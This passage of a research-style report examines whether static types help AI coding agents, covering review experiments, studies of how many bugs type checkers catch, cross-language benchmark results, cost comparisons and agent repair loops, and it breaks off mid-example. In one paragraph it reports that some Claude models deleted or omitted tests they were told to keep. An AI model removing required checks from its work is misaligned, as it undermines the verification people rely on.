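Nobody appears to have published a trial in which people review AI-written code with and without types. Rahman and colleagues compare eight earlier studies of how people judge or review generated code, and none of those they describe varied the types. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for research on which kinds of evidence improve the review of AI-authored pull requests. The kinds it suggests testing include records of where code came from and logs of how somebody validated it, but it doesn't mention types.

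The experiment with the closest setting is *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), in which 32 practitioners from 20 organizations reviewed four Python files, presented as pull requests and averaging 77 lines. Labels marked some passages as written by a language model, although people had written all of the code. Reviewers looked longer at labeled passages, by as much as 15 seconds (60%) on one 25-line passage. Many said they had also read these passages more thoroughly, but their eyes moved across the code in steps of about the same length as on unlabeled passages, which suggests that they hadn't. The researchers planted faults in the files to make the reviews realistic, but deliberately didn't score whether reviewers found them.

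A team choosing a policy on types needs that score, because looking longer at code doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision. Labeling the author as a human or an AI made no clear difference, but people accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025), programmers attempted a problem and then saw an AI-generated solution in JavaScript. They adopted more of the solution's code when it had comments. Type annotations could likewise make people more willing to accept generated code, whether or not it is right.

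A useful trial would therefore include both correct and faulty changes. Ideally, these would be pull requests that agents had written for existing projects, each involving several files, and the faults would be ones the models had really made. The researchers could start with typed code and remove the annotations to produce the other version, as Flint and colleagues did, so that the two behaved identically. If a model wrote the code twice instead, the versions might differ in more than their annotations. A third version with types only on function signatures would show whether the other annotations helped readers enough to justify the space they take up.

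This comparison should use only faults that a type checker accepts, because a team that enforces the check would catch the rest before review. Half of the reviewers of each version could see a report that the code had passed the checker, to separate the effect of the written types from the effect of knowing about the check. Some annotations should be deliberately wrong, since only one of Alznauer's participants noticed an annotation that was wrong by accident.

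The researchers should mainly measure how many faulty changes people approve and how many correct ones they reject. They should also record how long each review takes and how confident the reviewer is. The reviewers should be professionals using their normal tools.

This would take far more people than the eye-tracking experiments had. If reviewers approved 40% of faulty changes without types and 30% with them, the researchers would need about 350 reviews of faulty changes in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is roughly 175 people reviewing four faulty changes each. Adding the signatures-only version would take more people. If types led people to approve fewer faulty changes without rejecting more correct ones, the types would be helping reviewers. If people approved more changes of both kinds, faulty and correct, the annotations would only be making the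 code look more trustworthy.

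## How many bugs a type checker catches

When a team enforces type checking, the checker catches some errors before reviewers see the code. How much this helps reviewers depends on how common those errors are. The best estimates come from two studies of bugs in real projects. Researchers restored the faulty code, added types and ran a checker, which reported about 15% of the bugs in each study. Experiments with programmers can show whether type checking reduces the number of errors they leave behind, but not how often such errors occur in ordinary work. Comparisons of bug rates across hundreds of projects cover ordinary work, but those projects differ in many ways besides their use of types.

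### Errors left in finished programs

Gannon's 1977 experiment linked static typing to more reliable programs. *A Controlled Experiment to Assess the Benefits of Procedure Argument Type Checking* (Prechelt and Tichy, 1998) later isolated one part of type checking, using two versions of C. Programmers declare the type of each parameter in both, but only the compiler for the newer version, ANSI C, checks the arguments in each call against those declarations. In the older version, K&R C, a programmer can pass a number to a function that expects text and get no warning.

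Thirty-four people, most of them doctoral students, each wrote two programs, one in each version of C, using a library for building windows and buttons. The instructions spelled out every step, such as which function to attach to which button, so the main difficulty was calling the library correctly.

The median finished program contained one error with the check and two without it (p = .0016). Errors in calls to the library also lasted for less time, a median total of 0.3 hours per person with the check and 1.2 hours without it. People introduced these errors at about the same rate with or without the check, so it helped them remove mistakes rather than avoid making them.

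This is good evidence that type checking causes people to leave fewer errors of the kind it looks for. It doesn't mean that type checking halves the number of bugs in a program. Prechelt and Tichy designed the tasks to prevent other kinds of error, and warn that the experiment can't show what proportion of all errors involve calls like these.

### Adding types to old bugs

To estimate that proportion, Gao, Bird and Barr (2017), in *To Type or Not to Type*, sampled 400 bugs from JavaScript projects on GitHub, a site that hosts code along with its history. They treated each bug as follows:

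1. They found the change that fixed the bug, and confirmed by hand that it was a fix and not, for example, a new feature.
2. They restored the code as it stood just before the fix.
3. They read the bug report and the fix to learn what the code should have done.
4. They added type annotations around the lines that the fix changed, using `any` where a type was unrelated to the bug or too hard to work out.
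5. They ran TypeScript and Flow, a similar checker from Facebook, and counted the bug as detectable if the checker reported an error in that part of the code.

The annotations also had to be *consistent*, meaning that they would be right in a correct version of the program. In one of the paper's examples, a function adds its two arguments, and the program calls it with the number 3 and the text "0". JavaScript joins them as text, so the program prints 30. If the researchers declare both parameters to be numbers, the checker reports the call, and the declaration is still right after someone fixes the bug. Declaring the sum of two numbers to be a true-or-false value would also produce an error, but only because the annotation is wrong. Without the consistency rule, researchers could count any bug as detected by adding a wrong annotation like this one.

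TypeScript and Flow each detected 60 of the 400 bugs, or 15% (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 18.5%). Together they detected 63, so they mostly found the same ones. One author judged most of the bugs, but all three independently judged a shared set of 80, deciding whether TypeScript would catch each bug and whether Flow would. All three agreed on 138 of these 160 decisions.

The result depended heavily on the checker's settings. An older version of TypeScript would have caught only 38 of the bugs. The other 22 became detectable with strict null checking, the rule about missing values that is now part of TypeScript's strict option. By this count, the checker would catch about 9.5% of a team's bugs with that option off, instead of 15%.

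In most of the 337 bugs that neither checker could detect, the program didn't do what it was supposed to do. Gao and colleagues put 186 of them in a general category for such failures, and narrower categories, such as wrong conditions, brought the total to 78%. The `discounted` function that returned the discount instead of the price would be one of these failures. The next most common problem was text with the wrong contents, such as an incorrect web address, which still has the right type.

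Khan, Chen and colleagues (2021) did a similar study with mypy, *An Empirical Study of Type-Related Defects in Python Projects*. They tested consistency directly by requiring the annotations to produce an error in the faulty code and none in the fixed code. In one of their examples, a database search returns `None` when it finds nothing, and the program passes that result to a function that expects a dictionary. Annotating the search result as either a dictionary or `None` exposes the bug. Annotating it as always a dictionary doesn't count, because mypy would then report an error in the fixed version too.

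Mypy caught 43 of the 400 reported defects in the sample, or 11%. Only 219 of the 400 were failures that somebody had to correct. Nearly all of the others were improvements or new requirements that projects had labeled as defects. Mypy caught 33 of the 219, or 15%. This figure is fairer to compare with the JavaScript study, because its authors had removed improvements and new requirements from their sample by hand.

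The two figures probably agree so closely by luck. Even if the defects are independent, the 95% interval for 33 out of 219 runs from about 10% to 20%, and a quarter of the 400 came from a single project, Ansible. Some of the errors have also become less common. Seven of the 43 defects that mypy caught involved confusion between types of text, a frequent problem in Python 2 that Python 3 avoids by separating them. The largest category, with 14 defects, was missing values that the program failed to handle. These are still common, and they also made strict null checking so useful in the JavaScript study.

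### Why the true figure could be higher or lower

Both groups of researchers call their result a lower bound. They could count only bugs that someone had committed to a shared repository and later fixed there. Programmers find many type errors before committing the code, because the program often crashes the first time they run it.

Suppose a programmer working without a type checker makes 100 mistakes, 40 of which are type errors. By running and testing the code, the programmer finds and fixes 35 of the type errors and half of the other 60 mistakes. That leaves 35 bugs in the repository, of which five (14%) are type errors. A researcher studying the repository would count only those five, although a checker would have caught all 40.

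The bound therefore applies to how much a checker catches during development. The programmer in this example would have found 35 of the 40 type errors anyway. Catching those with a checker saves time, perhaps a lot given how long people took to fix type errors in Groovy, but it doesn't make the finished program more correct. For a team that mainly wants fewer bugs in its repository, 15% is an estimate of the benefit, and it could be too high or too low.

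The JavaScript study's estimate could be too high because the researchers had seen the fix. One fix replaced a variable's value with empty text whenever that value was missing. Gao and colleagues learned from it that the value could be missing, and they wrote an annotation to say so. The original programmer may not have known this, since the mistake was forgetting that the value could be missing. Another annotation elsewhere in the program might have forced the programmer to consider it, but only if somebody had written that annotation correctly. The study assumes that developers annotate their code thoroughly and fix every error the checker reports.

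Real type errors can also get past the tools. Oh and Oh (2024), in *Towards Effective Static Type-Error Detection for Python*, collected 68 of them from 20 open-source projects and found that existing tools together caught only 16. The tool they built themselves caught 34.

People also disagree about whether 15% is a lot. Flint and colleagues cite the same 60 bugs out of 400 as a sign that neither checker was particularly effective. Gao and colleagues showed their result to an engineering manager at Microsoft, who said that any change that cut committed bugs by 10% or more would be "a no-brainer" unless it did something like double development time. The manager's comparison is more useful because it weighs the bugs avoided against the effort of avoiding them. That effort looks small in Gao and colleagues' study, where exposing a bug took about two extra symbols or words of annotation on average.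 However, the researchers knew where to put the annotations, and they assumed that the rest of the code already had types.

### Bug rates across languages

If static types prevent bugs, one might expect projects in statically typed languages to have fewer of them. Ray and colleagues looked for such differences in an influential 2014 study of 729 GitHub projects in 17 languages. They counted a *commit* (a recorded change to the code) as a bug fix if its message contained a word such as "bug", "error" or "fix". They then fitted a regression model, which estimates the effect of several factors at once:

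log(expected bug fixes) = baseline + effects of commits, age, size and developers + effect of language

Bigger, older and busier projects have more bug fixes, and the first four effects adjust for this. The language effect measures how far a language is from the average after that adjustment. Because the model uses logarithms, C++'s effect of 0.23 means a C++ project had about 26% more bug-fixing commits than average (e^0.23 ≈ 1.26). Haskell, a statically typed language, had an effect of −0.23, which means about 21% fewer. Eleven of the 17 languages differed significantly from the average.

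In the original study, TypeScript had the lowest bug rate of all the languages, with an effect of −0.43, or about 35% fewer bug fixes, while JavaScript was slightly worse than average. This isn't reliable evidence for adding types to JavaScript, because the study misidentified many projects as TypeScript. It identified TypeScript by the file ending `.ts`, which some programs also use for files of translated text. Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2019), in *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality*, noticed that the data included TypeScript commits from 2003, years before the language existed. Only 16 of the 41 projects labeled TypeScript contained any, and the three largest of those contained type declarations but no code that runs. Ray and colleagues had found the misidentified files themselves. In a 2017 version of their study that corrected the error, TypeScript's effect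 was 0.15, in the opposite direction, and not significant.

Berger and colleagues also asked ten professional developers to judge 400 of the commits, and estimated that 36% of those labeled as bug fixes were not. One commit was labeled a fix because its message mentioned "infix operators". After cleaning the data, allowing for wrong labels and correcting for the number of languages tested, they found a significant difference for only four languages. C++ had more bug fixes than average, and Clojure, Haskell and Ruby had fewer. C++ and Haskell are statically typed, while Clojure and Ruby are dynamically typed, so the results don't favor either side. The differences were also small. Even for C++ and Clojure, the two extremes, the model's predicted ranges of bug fixes for individual projects overlapped substantially.

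Ray, Devanbu and Filkov (2019), in *Rebuttal to Berger et al., TOPLAS 2019*, replied that the new analysis largely confirmed their own. They had always described the effects as small and warned that something else might cause them, such as the kind of person who prefers a particular language. They called the statistical correction too strict, and pointed out that seven of the nine significant effects in their 2017 version survived a milder one. They also rechecked 12 of the commits that Berger's developers had decided were not bug fixes, and judged 10 to be real fixes.

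The last point raises reasonable doubt about the 36%, but 12 commits are too few to support a different figure, and the people who rechecked them were defending their own labels. *FSE/CACM Rebuttal²* (Berger, Maj and colleagues, 2019) answered that the choice of correction affects only one language. It also noted that 26 of 30 papers that discussed the original results described languages as causing more or fewer bugs, a much stronger conclusion than the data allowed. Furia and colleagues later reanalyzed the dataset with Bayesian methods, but a different statistical method can't show which commits really fixed bugs.

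Both sides accept that the differences between languages are small and may not exist. A benefit of 15% would be very hard to see in such data, so this doesn't contradict that estimate. If types prevented 15% of bug-fixing commits, their effect in the regression would be about −0.16. Clojure has no static types, but its effect in Berger's final analysis was −0.15, so differences unrelated to static typing can be about as large as a 15% benefit from types.

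These other differences are *confounders*, factors that vary between the groups and also affect the outcome. Berger and colleagues give several that matter here:

- **Age.** Bug rates generally fall as a project gets older, which makes languages with many mature projects look safer.
- **Purpose.** An operating system is harder to get right than a browser game, and programmers choose different languages for them.
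- **People.** A tenth of the developers made half of the commits, so a few people's habits can affect the result for a whole language.
- **Habits of description.** Some projects write "fix" in messages about formatting. One project says that it "closes" bugs rather than fixing them, so the keyword search missed many of its fixes.
- **Choice of projects.** The study picked the most popular projects for each language, and as a result included 18 variants of the software behind bitcoin.

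A team's reason for adopting types is another confounder. The team may be unusually careful, or its code may have been causing problems, and either would affect the number of bugs whether or not the types helped.

TypeScript and JavaScript are nearly the same apart from types, so comparing them avoids some of these problems. *To Type or Not to Type?* (Bogner and Merkel, 2022) compared 604 GitHub projects in the two languages, with over 16 million lines of code in total. The TypeScript projects had fewer *code smells*, patterns that suggest poor design. According to Flint and colleagues' summary, the TypeScript code was also easier to understand but not significantly less prone to bugs. Projects that used `any` less tended to do better on the other measures, but they didn't have fewer bugs either.

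This is weak evidence against a large reduction in bugs, and a reason to doubt anyone who promises one. It is consistent with a checker that stops 15% of them. The teams that chose TypeScript may have been building more complicated applications or recording their fixes more diligently. The favorable result on code smells may also reflect the teams rather than the types. The studies that added types to old buggy code compare each program with itself, so these differences can't affect them. They give the better estimate, even though they cover far less code.

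### From 15% to a team's own bugs

Suppose a team without a type checker finds 200 bugs in its repository in a year. At a detection rate of 15%, thorough annotation and an enforced check would have stopped 30 of them, or between 23 and 37 using the interval from the JavaScript study. Without strict null checking, the number falls to 19. Even at the 15% rate, the other 170 bugs would remain, so types can't replace tests or review.

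Some of the 30 bugs would have mattered more than others. Gao and colleagues found that at least seven of the 63 detectable bugs had reached a released version of the software. This count is conservative because some projects don't mark their releases, but many of the bugs may have affected only other developers.

These figures all describe mistakes people made before coding agents existed. The JavaScript bug reports date from 2015 or earlier and the Python ones from 2015 to 2018. A model may make different mistakes, and the table shows how that would change the result. Its first row uses the team's 200 bugs, and the other rows are hypothetical.

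| Who writes the code | Bugs a checker would stop | Other bugs | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | 170 | 15% |
| A model that makes half as many type errors | 15 | 170 | 8% |
| A model that makes twice as many type errors | 60 | 170 | 26% |
| A model that makes twice as many other errors | 30 | 340 | 8% |

The second and fourth rows have the same percentage, but the checker stops twice as many bugs in the fourth. A low detection rate can mean there are few type errors to catch, or that the model makes so many other mistakes that type errors are a small share of the total. In the second case, the checker is just as useful as it would be without those other mistakes, but the team also needs much better tests. The number of bugs stopped is therefore a better guide than the percentage when a team decides whether the checker is worth using.

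Type checkers could catch a larger or smaller share of the bugs in AI-generated code than in code written by people. A model can call a method that doesn't exist, which a checker would report. But an agent that runs its code before submitting it will find many of these errors itself, as programmers do, and the bugs that remain will more often be misunderstandings of the task. Models also produce more code, so the total number of type errors could grow even if there are fewer per line.

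A team can estimate what share of its own bugs a type checker would catch by repeating the JavaScript procedure on recent bugs in code that its agents wrote. Gao and colleagues allowed ten minutes for each bug, which was enough for all but 18 of the 400, so 50 bugs would take one person about a day. If the checker caught eight of the 50, or 16%, the 95% interval would run from about 8% to 29%. That range is wide, but the estimate would be based on the team's own code and the models it uses now.

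## Choosing a language the model writes well

A type checker that stops 15% of bugs is little help if the model makes many more mistakes in the typed language. On small problems, recent coding agents succeed about as often in statically typed languages as in dynamically typed ones, though they often use more tokens, which costs more. Older and smaller models still do badly in some less common typed languages. On larger tasks in real projects, success rates differ a lot between languages, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to the language.

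### Translated exercises and real projects

A fair comparison between languages requires the same problems in each, so *MultiPL-E* (2022) automatically translated the function signatures, examples and tests from two collections of short Python exercises into 18 other languages. Models then wrote the function bodies. The paper reported pass@1, the chance that a single attempt passes every test. Codex, an OpenAI model and the strongest of the three tested, scored 45.9% in Python on one collection and did about as well in C++, JavaScript, Scala and TypeScript.

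Repository-level benchmarks are closer to a developer's job. An agent receives a real project and a problem report, edits the files, and succeeds if the project's tests pass. Multi-SWE-bench covers seven languages, and SWE-PolyBench covers Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript, according to *SWE-rebench V2* (2026). SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks from 42 projects, according to the survey *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* (2026).

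*SWE-Trail* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, reports some of the newest results by language. Its best agent resolved 65.7% of the SWE-bench Multilingual tasks. Its highest rate was in Rust (75.2%) and its lowest was in Go (37.3%), both of which have static types. It resolved a larger share of tasks in JavaScript (71.0%) than in TypeScript (61.1%), but there were only 12 TypeScript tasks, so a rough 95% interval for the TypeScript rate runs from 34% to 83%.

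On a different set of repository tasks, where the best success rate was just over 35%, *RepoLaunch* (2026) found Java the easiest language and Rust the hardest. Rust ranked first on the other benchmark, but the two papers tested different agents on different projects, so neither ranking shows how hard Rust itself is for a model.

### What else affects the scores

Differences in task difficulty could produce that reversal, because repository benchmarks don't give agents the same task in two languages. If the Rust projects happen to have simpler bugs than the Go projects, Rust will look easier.

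Translated exercises avoid this problem, but the way the prompt is translated can affect the score too. Perl functions don't have named parameters, so MultiPL-E adds lines to the prompt that name the arguments. Without those lines, Codex's pass rate in Perl fell by 8%. Using a different style of comment lowered its PHP score by 3.1%.

Training data also contains far more code in some languages than in others. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, 2026) reports that The Stack v2, a public collection of code for training models, contains about 200 gigabytes each of Java and Python after deduplication. It contains only 12 gigabytes of Rust and even less OCaml. AI companies rarely publish their training data, so researchers have to assume that its proportions are similar.

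Languages also differ in how type errors affect test results. A program that doesn't compile fails every test, as *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) points out, whereas a Python program with a type error can still pass if no test reaches the faulty line. This could make typed languages look worse than they are, but it apparently made little difference to Codex's results. When *MultiPL-E* ran Codex's TypeScript programs without checking the types, the pass rate didn't change significantly (p = .14), which suggests that most of the programs the compiler rejected were broken anyway.

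### Results for recent models

In *Perish or Flourish?*, Lang, Lang and colleagues (2026) gave 721 problems from LeetCode, a website for practicing programming, to OpenAI's GPT-5. They compared Java with three languages that support functional programming, a style that builds programs from functions and avoids changing stored data. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Language | Passed all tests | Failed to compile | Passed, among programs that compiled |
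|---|---|---|---|
| Haskell | 42.3% | 24.3% | 56% |
| OCaml | 52.2% | 13.7% | 60% |
| Scala | 58.4% | 9.3% | 64% |
| Java | 61.1% | 4.6% | 64% |

All four languages have static types, so types alone can't explain why Haskell was 19 points behind Java. Among programs that compiled, the gap was only 8 points. But that figure may be too low if the programs that failed to compile were mostly attempts at the harder problems. OCaml has improved the most relative to Java. GPT-3.5 passed fewer than half as many problems in OCaml as in Java, while GPT-5 passed 85% as many.

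The researchers turned off GPT-5's reasoning and allowed one attempt, with no chance to compile the code and fix it. LeetCode doesn't support Haskell or OCaml, so they had to generate the starting code for those languages from the Python version. A team using a coding agent should expect fewer compile failures than the researchers saw.

A program that avoids a compilation failure may still be incorrect. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) found that access to a compiler raised one small model's compilation success rate by 79 percentage points, to 97.4%, but the number of correct solutions didn't change significantly across the models tested. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) had a more encouraging result for writing unit tests. When a DeepSeek model worked alone, 44% of its Java tests ran successfully, compared with 71% to 89% when it worked as part of a coding agent.

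Newer models have fewer problems with Rust than older ones did. Jacopin (2026), in *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, asked models to write a priority queue, a data structure that returns its smallest item first. Claude Haiku 3, an older small model, wrote a working version in Python but produced no valid Rust. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and Opus 4.6 all passed every test in Rust, while 62% of Mistral Medium's Rust programs compiled.

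Jacopin was studying where to put tests, and he attributes the differences to test placement rather than to the difficulty of Rust. He points out that three versions of Opus wrote working Rust but left out the tests they were supposed to keep. That shows Opus could write Rust, but it doesn't explain why Haiku 3 couldn't. This was also a single task, so it can't show how well any of the models write Rust in general.

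Cheng, Ringoot and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model Cross-Language AI Coding Agent Performance*, asked agents to rewrite standard algorithms to run on several processor cores at once. GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced correct code from the first prompt in C++, Python and Julia. On sorting algorithms, Cursor's Composer 2.0 needed one prompt in C++, three in Python and five in Julia, where it repeatedly confused types such as 32-bit and 64-bit integers. C++, the only one of the three that requires static types, was the easiest for Composer. But the researchers also required a particular library for Julia, and the models often misused that library, so the extra prompts weren't all due to the language.

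Wu and colleagues compared languages more directly. They used 100 contest problems in which a program reads some input and prints an answer, so the same tests work in any language. Agents running five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved the problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. The agents could run the tests and had up to 40 turns. Accuracy varied little by language, except that Google's Gemma did much worse in OCaml. Token use varied more. On the same problems, every model used 28% to 69% more tokens in OCaml than in Python.

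### Whether types or training data explain the differences

Some researchers argue that types help models by making the context explicit. Java code can declare that `customer` is a `Customer`, while a model completing a line of Python may have to infer it. In *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful*, Kotti, Dritsa and colleagues (2025) measured *perplexity*, which is lower when the next token is easier for a model to predict. Consistent with the argument, perplexity across 2,254 files was lower in strongly typed languages than in dynamically typed ones.

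Predictable code isn't necessarily easier to get right, however. Much of a Java file may be predictable because the language requires so much boilerplate. *MultiPL-E* compared Codex's scores with perplexity figures from an earlier study and found no strong relationship. Perplexity was highest for JavaScript and TypeScript, the languages in which Codex did best.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, tested six models on translated exercises in 12 languages and found similar pass rates in statically and dynamically typed languages. Across all six models, the averages were 70.8% in the statically typed languages and 71.9% in the dynamically typed ones. For GPT-5, they were 85.2% and 86.0%. If types made code much easier to write correctly, the statically typed languages should have had higher pass rates. Scores varied far more within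 each group than between the two. GPT-5 scored 72.5% in Swift and 92.5% in TypeScript, both statically typed.

Even these averages may depend on flaws in the exercises. GPT-5 scored 75% in Python on this benchmark, but 95.7% on the original Python exercises the benchmark was derived from. The model's skill in Python can't have differed that much between the two tests. If it had scored 95.7% on both, the average for dynamically typed languages would have been about four points higher, which is more than the difference between the two groups.

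The other explanation is that models write popular languages better because their training data contains more code in them. Codex did best on average in the most common languages, with exceptions such as Lua, which was its ninth-best language despite accounting for only 0.2% of activity on GitHub. *StarCoder* (2023), about a model trained on public code, reports high performance in Swift, which wasn't in the training set.

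Results for Elixir, a less common language, are inconsistent too. Valim (2026), in *Why Elixir is the best language for AI*, cites a Tencent study of 20 languages in which models had their highest completion rate in Elixir. Valim created Elixir, so he has an interest in that result. In *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?*, Endoh, one of Ruby's developers, ran a different task twice in Elixir and twice in Ruby. The Elixir runs cost $0.71 and $1.20, and the Ruby runs cost $0.38 each.

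Wu's token counts allow a rough comparison of the two explanations. Python and Java have about the same amount of public training data, but only Java requires types. Rust and OCaml also have static types but much less public training data.

| Model | Java | Rust | OCaml |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.85 | 1.07 | 1.44 |
| Qwen | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.69 |
| GLM | 1.34 | 1.57 | 1.54 |

*Output tokens relative to Python on the same problems (Python = 1)*

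For Qwen and GLM, Java took significantly more tokens than Python, although the two languages have similar amounts of training data. Java's types might account for this, but so might its other wordy requirements. OCaml took more tokens than Java for all three models, which fits the idea that unfamiliar languages take more tokens. Yet Qwen used no more tokens in Rust than in Java, even though Rust has about one-sixteenth as much public training data. The amount of training data seems to matter most for weaker models and uncommon languages. Neither it nor static typing reliably predicts how the popular languages rank.

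### The same language with and without types

The cleanest comparison is in MultiPL-E, which changed only the types. When it replaced every type in the TypeScript function signatures with `any`, Codex's pass rate fell by 2.5% (p < .001). When it removed the annotations from the Python signatures, the pass rate didn't change significantly (p = .23). The paper suggests that a model does better when TypeScript looks like the good TypeScript in its training data, and that types don't generally guide a model to the answer. The effect was small, and Codex, a 2022 model, was completing short functions whose signatures it hadn't written.

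Endoh tested what happens when an agent has to write the types itself. In March 2026, he had Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, build a small version of Git and then add more commands to it. The agent did this 20 times in each language. He tested Python both without required types and with a requirement that the code be fully annotated and pass mypy's strict checks.

| | Average cost | Average time | Lines of code |
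|---|---|---|---|
| Python | $0.38 | 75 seconds | 235 |
| Python with strict mypy | $0.57 | 125 seconds | 326 |
| JavaScript | $0.39 | 81 seconds | 248 |
| TypeScript | $0.62 | 133 seconds | 310 |
| Ruby | $0.36 | 73 seconds | 219 |
| Ruby with the Steep type checker | $0.84 | 187 seconds | 304 |

Every run in the table passed its tests, so the experiment can't show whether types made the programs more or less correct. Types added 50% to the cost of the Python program and more than doubled the cost of the Ruby one. The extra cost covers writing the annotations, running the checker and fixing what it reports. According to InfoQ (2026), Endoh thinks TypeScript cost more than JavaScript because the model had to write annotations, and probably also because it used more tokens reasoning about types.

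Endoh acknowledges his possible bias towards Ruby and says that types may be more useful in larger programs. His agents also started from an empty directory, whereas an agent changing an existing project could save tokens by reading types that are already there. For a team working on established code, the extra 19 cents for typed Python is therefore an estimate of what types cost before subtracting any such savings.

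### Measuring a model on a team's own work

Published rankings may not apply to a team's own model. *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025) tested whether projects written by coding agents would run. Claude succeeded with 80% of its Java projects, the same rate as in Python, while Gemini and Codex succeeded with only 24% to 28% of theirs. These results would give Gemini and Codex users a strong reason to avoid Java, but would give Claude users none.

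A company's records won't settle the choice of language either. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a company that switched from Anthropic's Opus to a GLM model running on its own hardware. The share of commits that were fixes rose from 42% to 63% in TypeScript and from 48% to 87% in Python. The paper credits TypeScript's compiler with catching errors before they needed separate fixes. That is plausible, but the Python and TypeScript code did different jobs, and the work may have differed before and after the switch.

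A team can get a better answer by giving its agent the same tasks in both languages:

1. **Choose the two options.** If the decision is whether to require types, compare the same language with and without them, such as Python with mypy's strict checks and Python without annotations. Comparing Python with Rust would test many other differences as well.
2. **Collect about 50 tasks the team has already finished.** Pick ones that a test can check from outside the program, for example by sending a request to a server and examining the response. The same tests will then work for both versions. Most of the tasks should change existing code.
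3. **Prepare both starting points.** For TypeScript or Python, a tool can remove the annotations from typed code. For two unrelated languages, somebody has to rewrite a small part of the system, and an experienced user of the second language should check the result.
4. **Keep some tests hidden.** Let the agent run the others while it works, then use the hidden ones for the score.
5. **Run each task at least three times in each version.** Use the same model, settings and limits. The agent should have the normal tools for each language, including the type checker.
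6. **Record how each run ended and what it cost.** Note whether it passed, failed to compile, failed a test or ran out of time, along with the tokens used, any help from a person and any escape hatches in the code.

The team should compare the results task by task, because some tasks are much harder than others. Suppose it runs each of 50 tasks once per version, and the agent solves 40 without types and 36 with them. Eight are solved only in the untyped version and four only in the typed one. The untyped version is 8 points ahead, but the 95% interval runs from 5 points behind to 21 points ahead. With 200 tasks and the same proportions, the interval would run from about 1 to 15 points ahead. Repeating each task reduces the effect of luck in individual runs, but it can't make up for having too few tasks.

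Cost comparisons should include failed runs, since the team pays for those too. If each run cost the same as Endoh's Python programs, the 50 untyped runs would cost $19.00, or about 48 cents per solved task. The typed runs would cost $28.50, or 79 cents per solved task. The 32-cent difference equals the cost of 19 seconds of an engineer's time at $60 an hour. For tasks this small, having somebody sort out four more failures would matter much more than the extra tokens.

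The team should decide beforehand how large a loss in accuracy would rule out the typed version. It should also keep the tasks and rerun them when it changes models, because a newer model isn't always better at everything. Jacopin found that Claude Haiku 3 kept the tests he put in its Python prompts, Haiku 3.5 deleted them all, and Haiku 4.5 kept them again.

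## Running the type checker in the agent's loop

Coding agents can run a type checker and fix the errors it reports before anyone reviews the code. In Java or Rust, a single type error stops the program from compiling, so the agent can't run any tests, even on the parts it got right. In Python and TypeScript, the agent can run tests despite type errors, but with a type checker it doesn't have to trace a failure back to the faulty line. Models can repair most type errors, but many of the repaired programs still fail their tests.

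### What the 94% figure counts

The widely repeated figure that 94% of compile errors in AI-generated code are type errors comes from *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Niels Mündler, Jingxuan He and others. They tested six open-weight models with 2 to 34 billion parameters (three sizes of Gemma 2, plus DeepSeek Coder, CodeLlama and Qwen2.5) on short TypeScript functions. All six are older and weaker than the models in current coding agents.

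For the task of writing a function from a description, the published counts and pass rates give this breakdown:

| Result | Attempts | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | about 3,580 | 58% |
| Compiled but failed a test | about 2,000 | 33% |
| Did not compile because of a type error | 492 | 8% |
| Did not compile because of a syntax error | 48 | 1% |

Type errors caused 91% of the compile failures on this task, close to the paper's overall average of 94%. But they caused only about 19% of all failed attempts, because most of the wrong programs compiled. A type checker would therefore have missed about four in five failures on this task, so the 94% should not be read as the share of all faults that a type checker would catch.

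The category is also broad, since it contains every compile error that isn't a syntax error, such as using a variable that doesn't exist or forgetting to return a value. Some of the rejected code might have worked. In one of the paper's examples, a model started with an empty list and added numbers to it. TypeScript inferred that the list could never contain anything, so it rejected the line that added a number, although JavaScript would have run it.

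The newer results from Lang and colleagues can't confirm the 94%, because they combine syntax and type errors. They do show that compile errors account for a much larger share of failed attempts in some languages than in others. With GPT-5, the share was 12% in Java, 22% in Scala, 29% in OCaml and 42% in Haskell. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5, the share of all attempts that failed to compile fell from 10.4% to 4.6% in Java, but only from 25.5% to 24.3% in Haskell.

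### From error message to repair

All these models had one attempt and no compiler. An agent with a compiler or type checker can go through a loop:

1. **Generate.** The model edits one or more files.
2. **Check.** The agent runs the type checker on the project.
3. **Return the diagnostics.** The checker's output, which normally gives a file, a line, an error code and a short explanation for each error, becomes part of the text the model reads next.
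4. **Repair.** The model edits the code again.
5. **Check again.** The agent reruns the checker on the whole project, because a repair in one file can cause an error in another.

The agent repeats the last three steps until no errors remain or it reaches a limit, and then runs the tests.

*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* reports a test in which six models each had one attempt to repair 540 programs that had failed to compile, given the task description and the compiler's error. Qwen2.5, the best of the six, got 83% of the programs to compile but only 57% to pass their tests, so nearly a third of those that compiled were still wrong. The smallest Gemma model got 28% to compile and 12% to pass. (These percentages combine the paper's two sets of exercises.) An agent with several attempts should do better, but it needs the tests as well as the type checker to determine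 when it has finished.

### A repair that stopped halfway

In longer sessions, an agent can also lose track of an error it has already seen. *Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a test of a system in which a second model, the critic, reads the agent's session and sometimes sends the agent a note. The agent was working on the code of Proton's web applications and had to write a function that takes the ID of an email label. The function should return the same ID for a built-in mailbox, such as the inbox, and "custom" for a label that the user created.

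On its 37th turn, the agent ran the TypeScript compiler and got two errors for this function. One said that the returned value didn't match the declared type. The other concerned the search for the label in the list of built-in IDs, shown here in simplified form:

```typescript
// Rejected: labelID can be any string
Object.values(MAILBOX_LABEL_IDS).includes(labelID)

// Accepted
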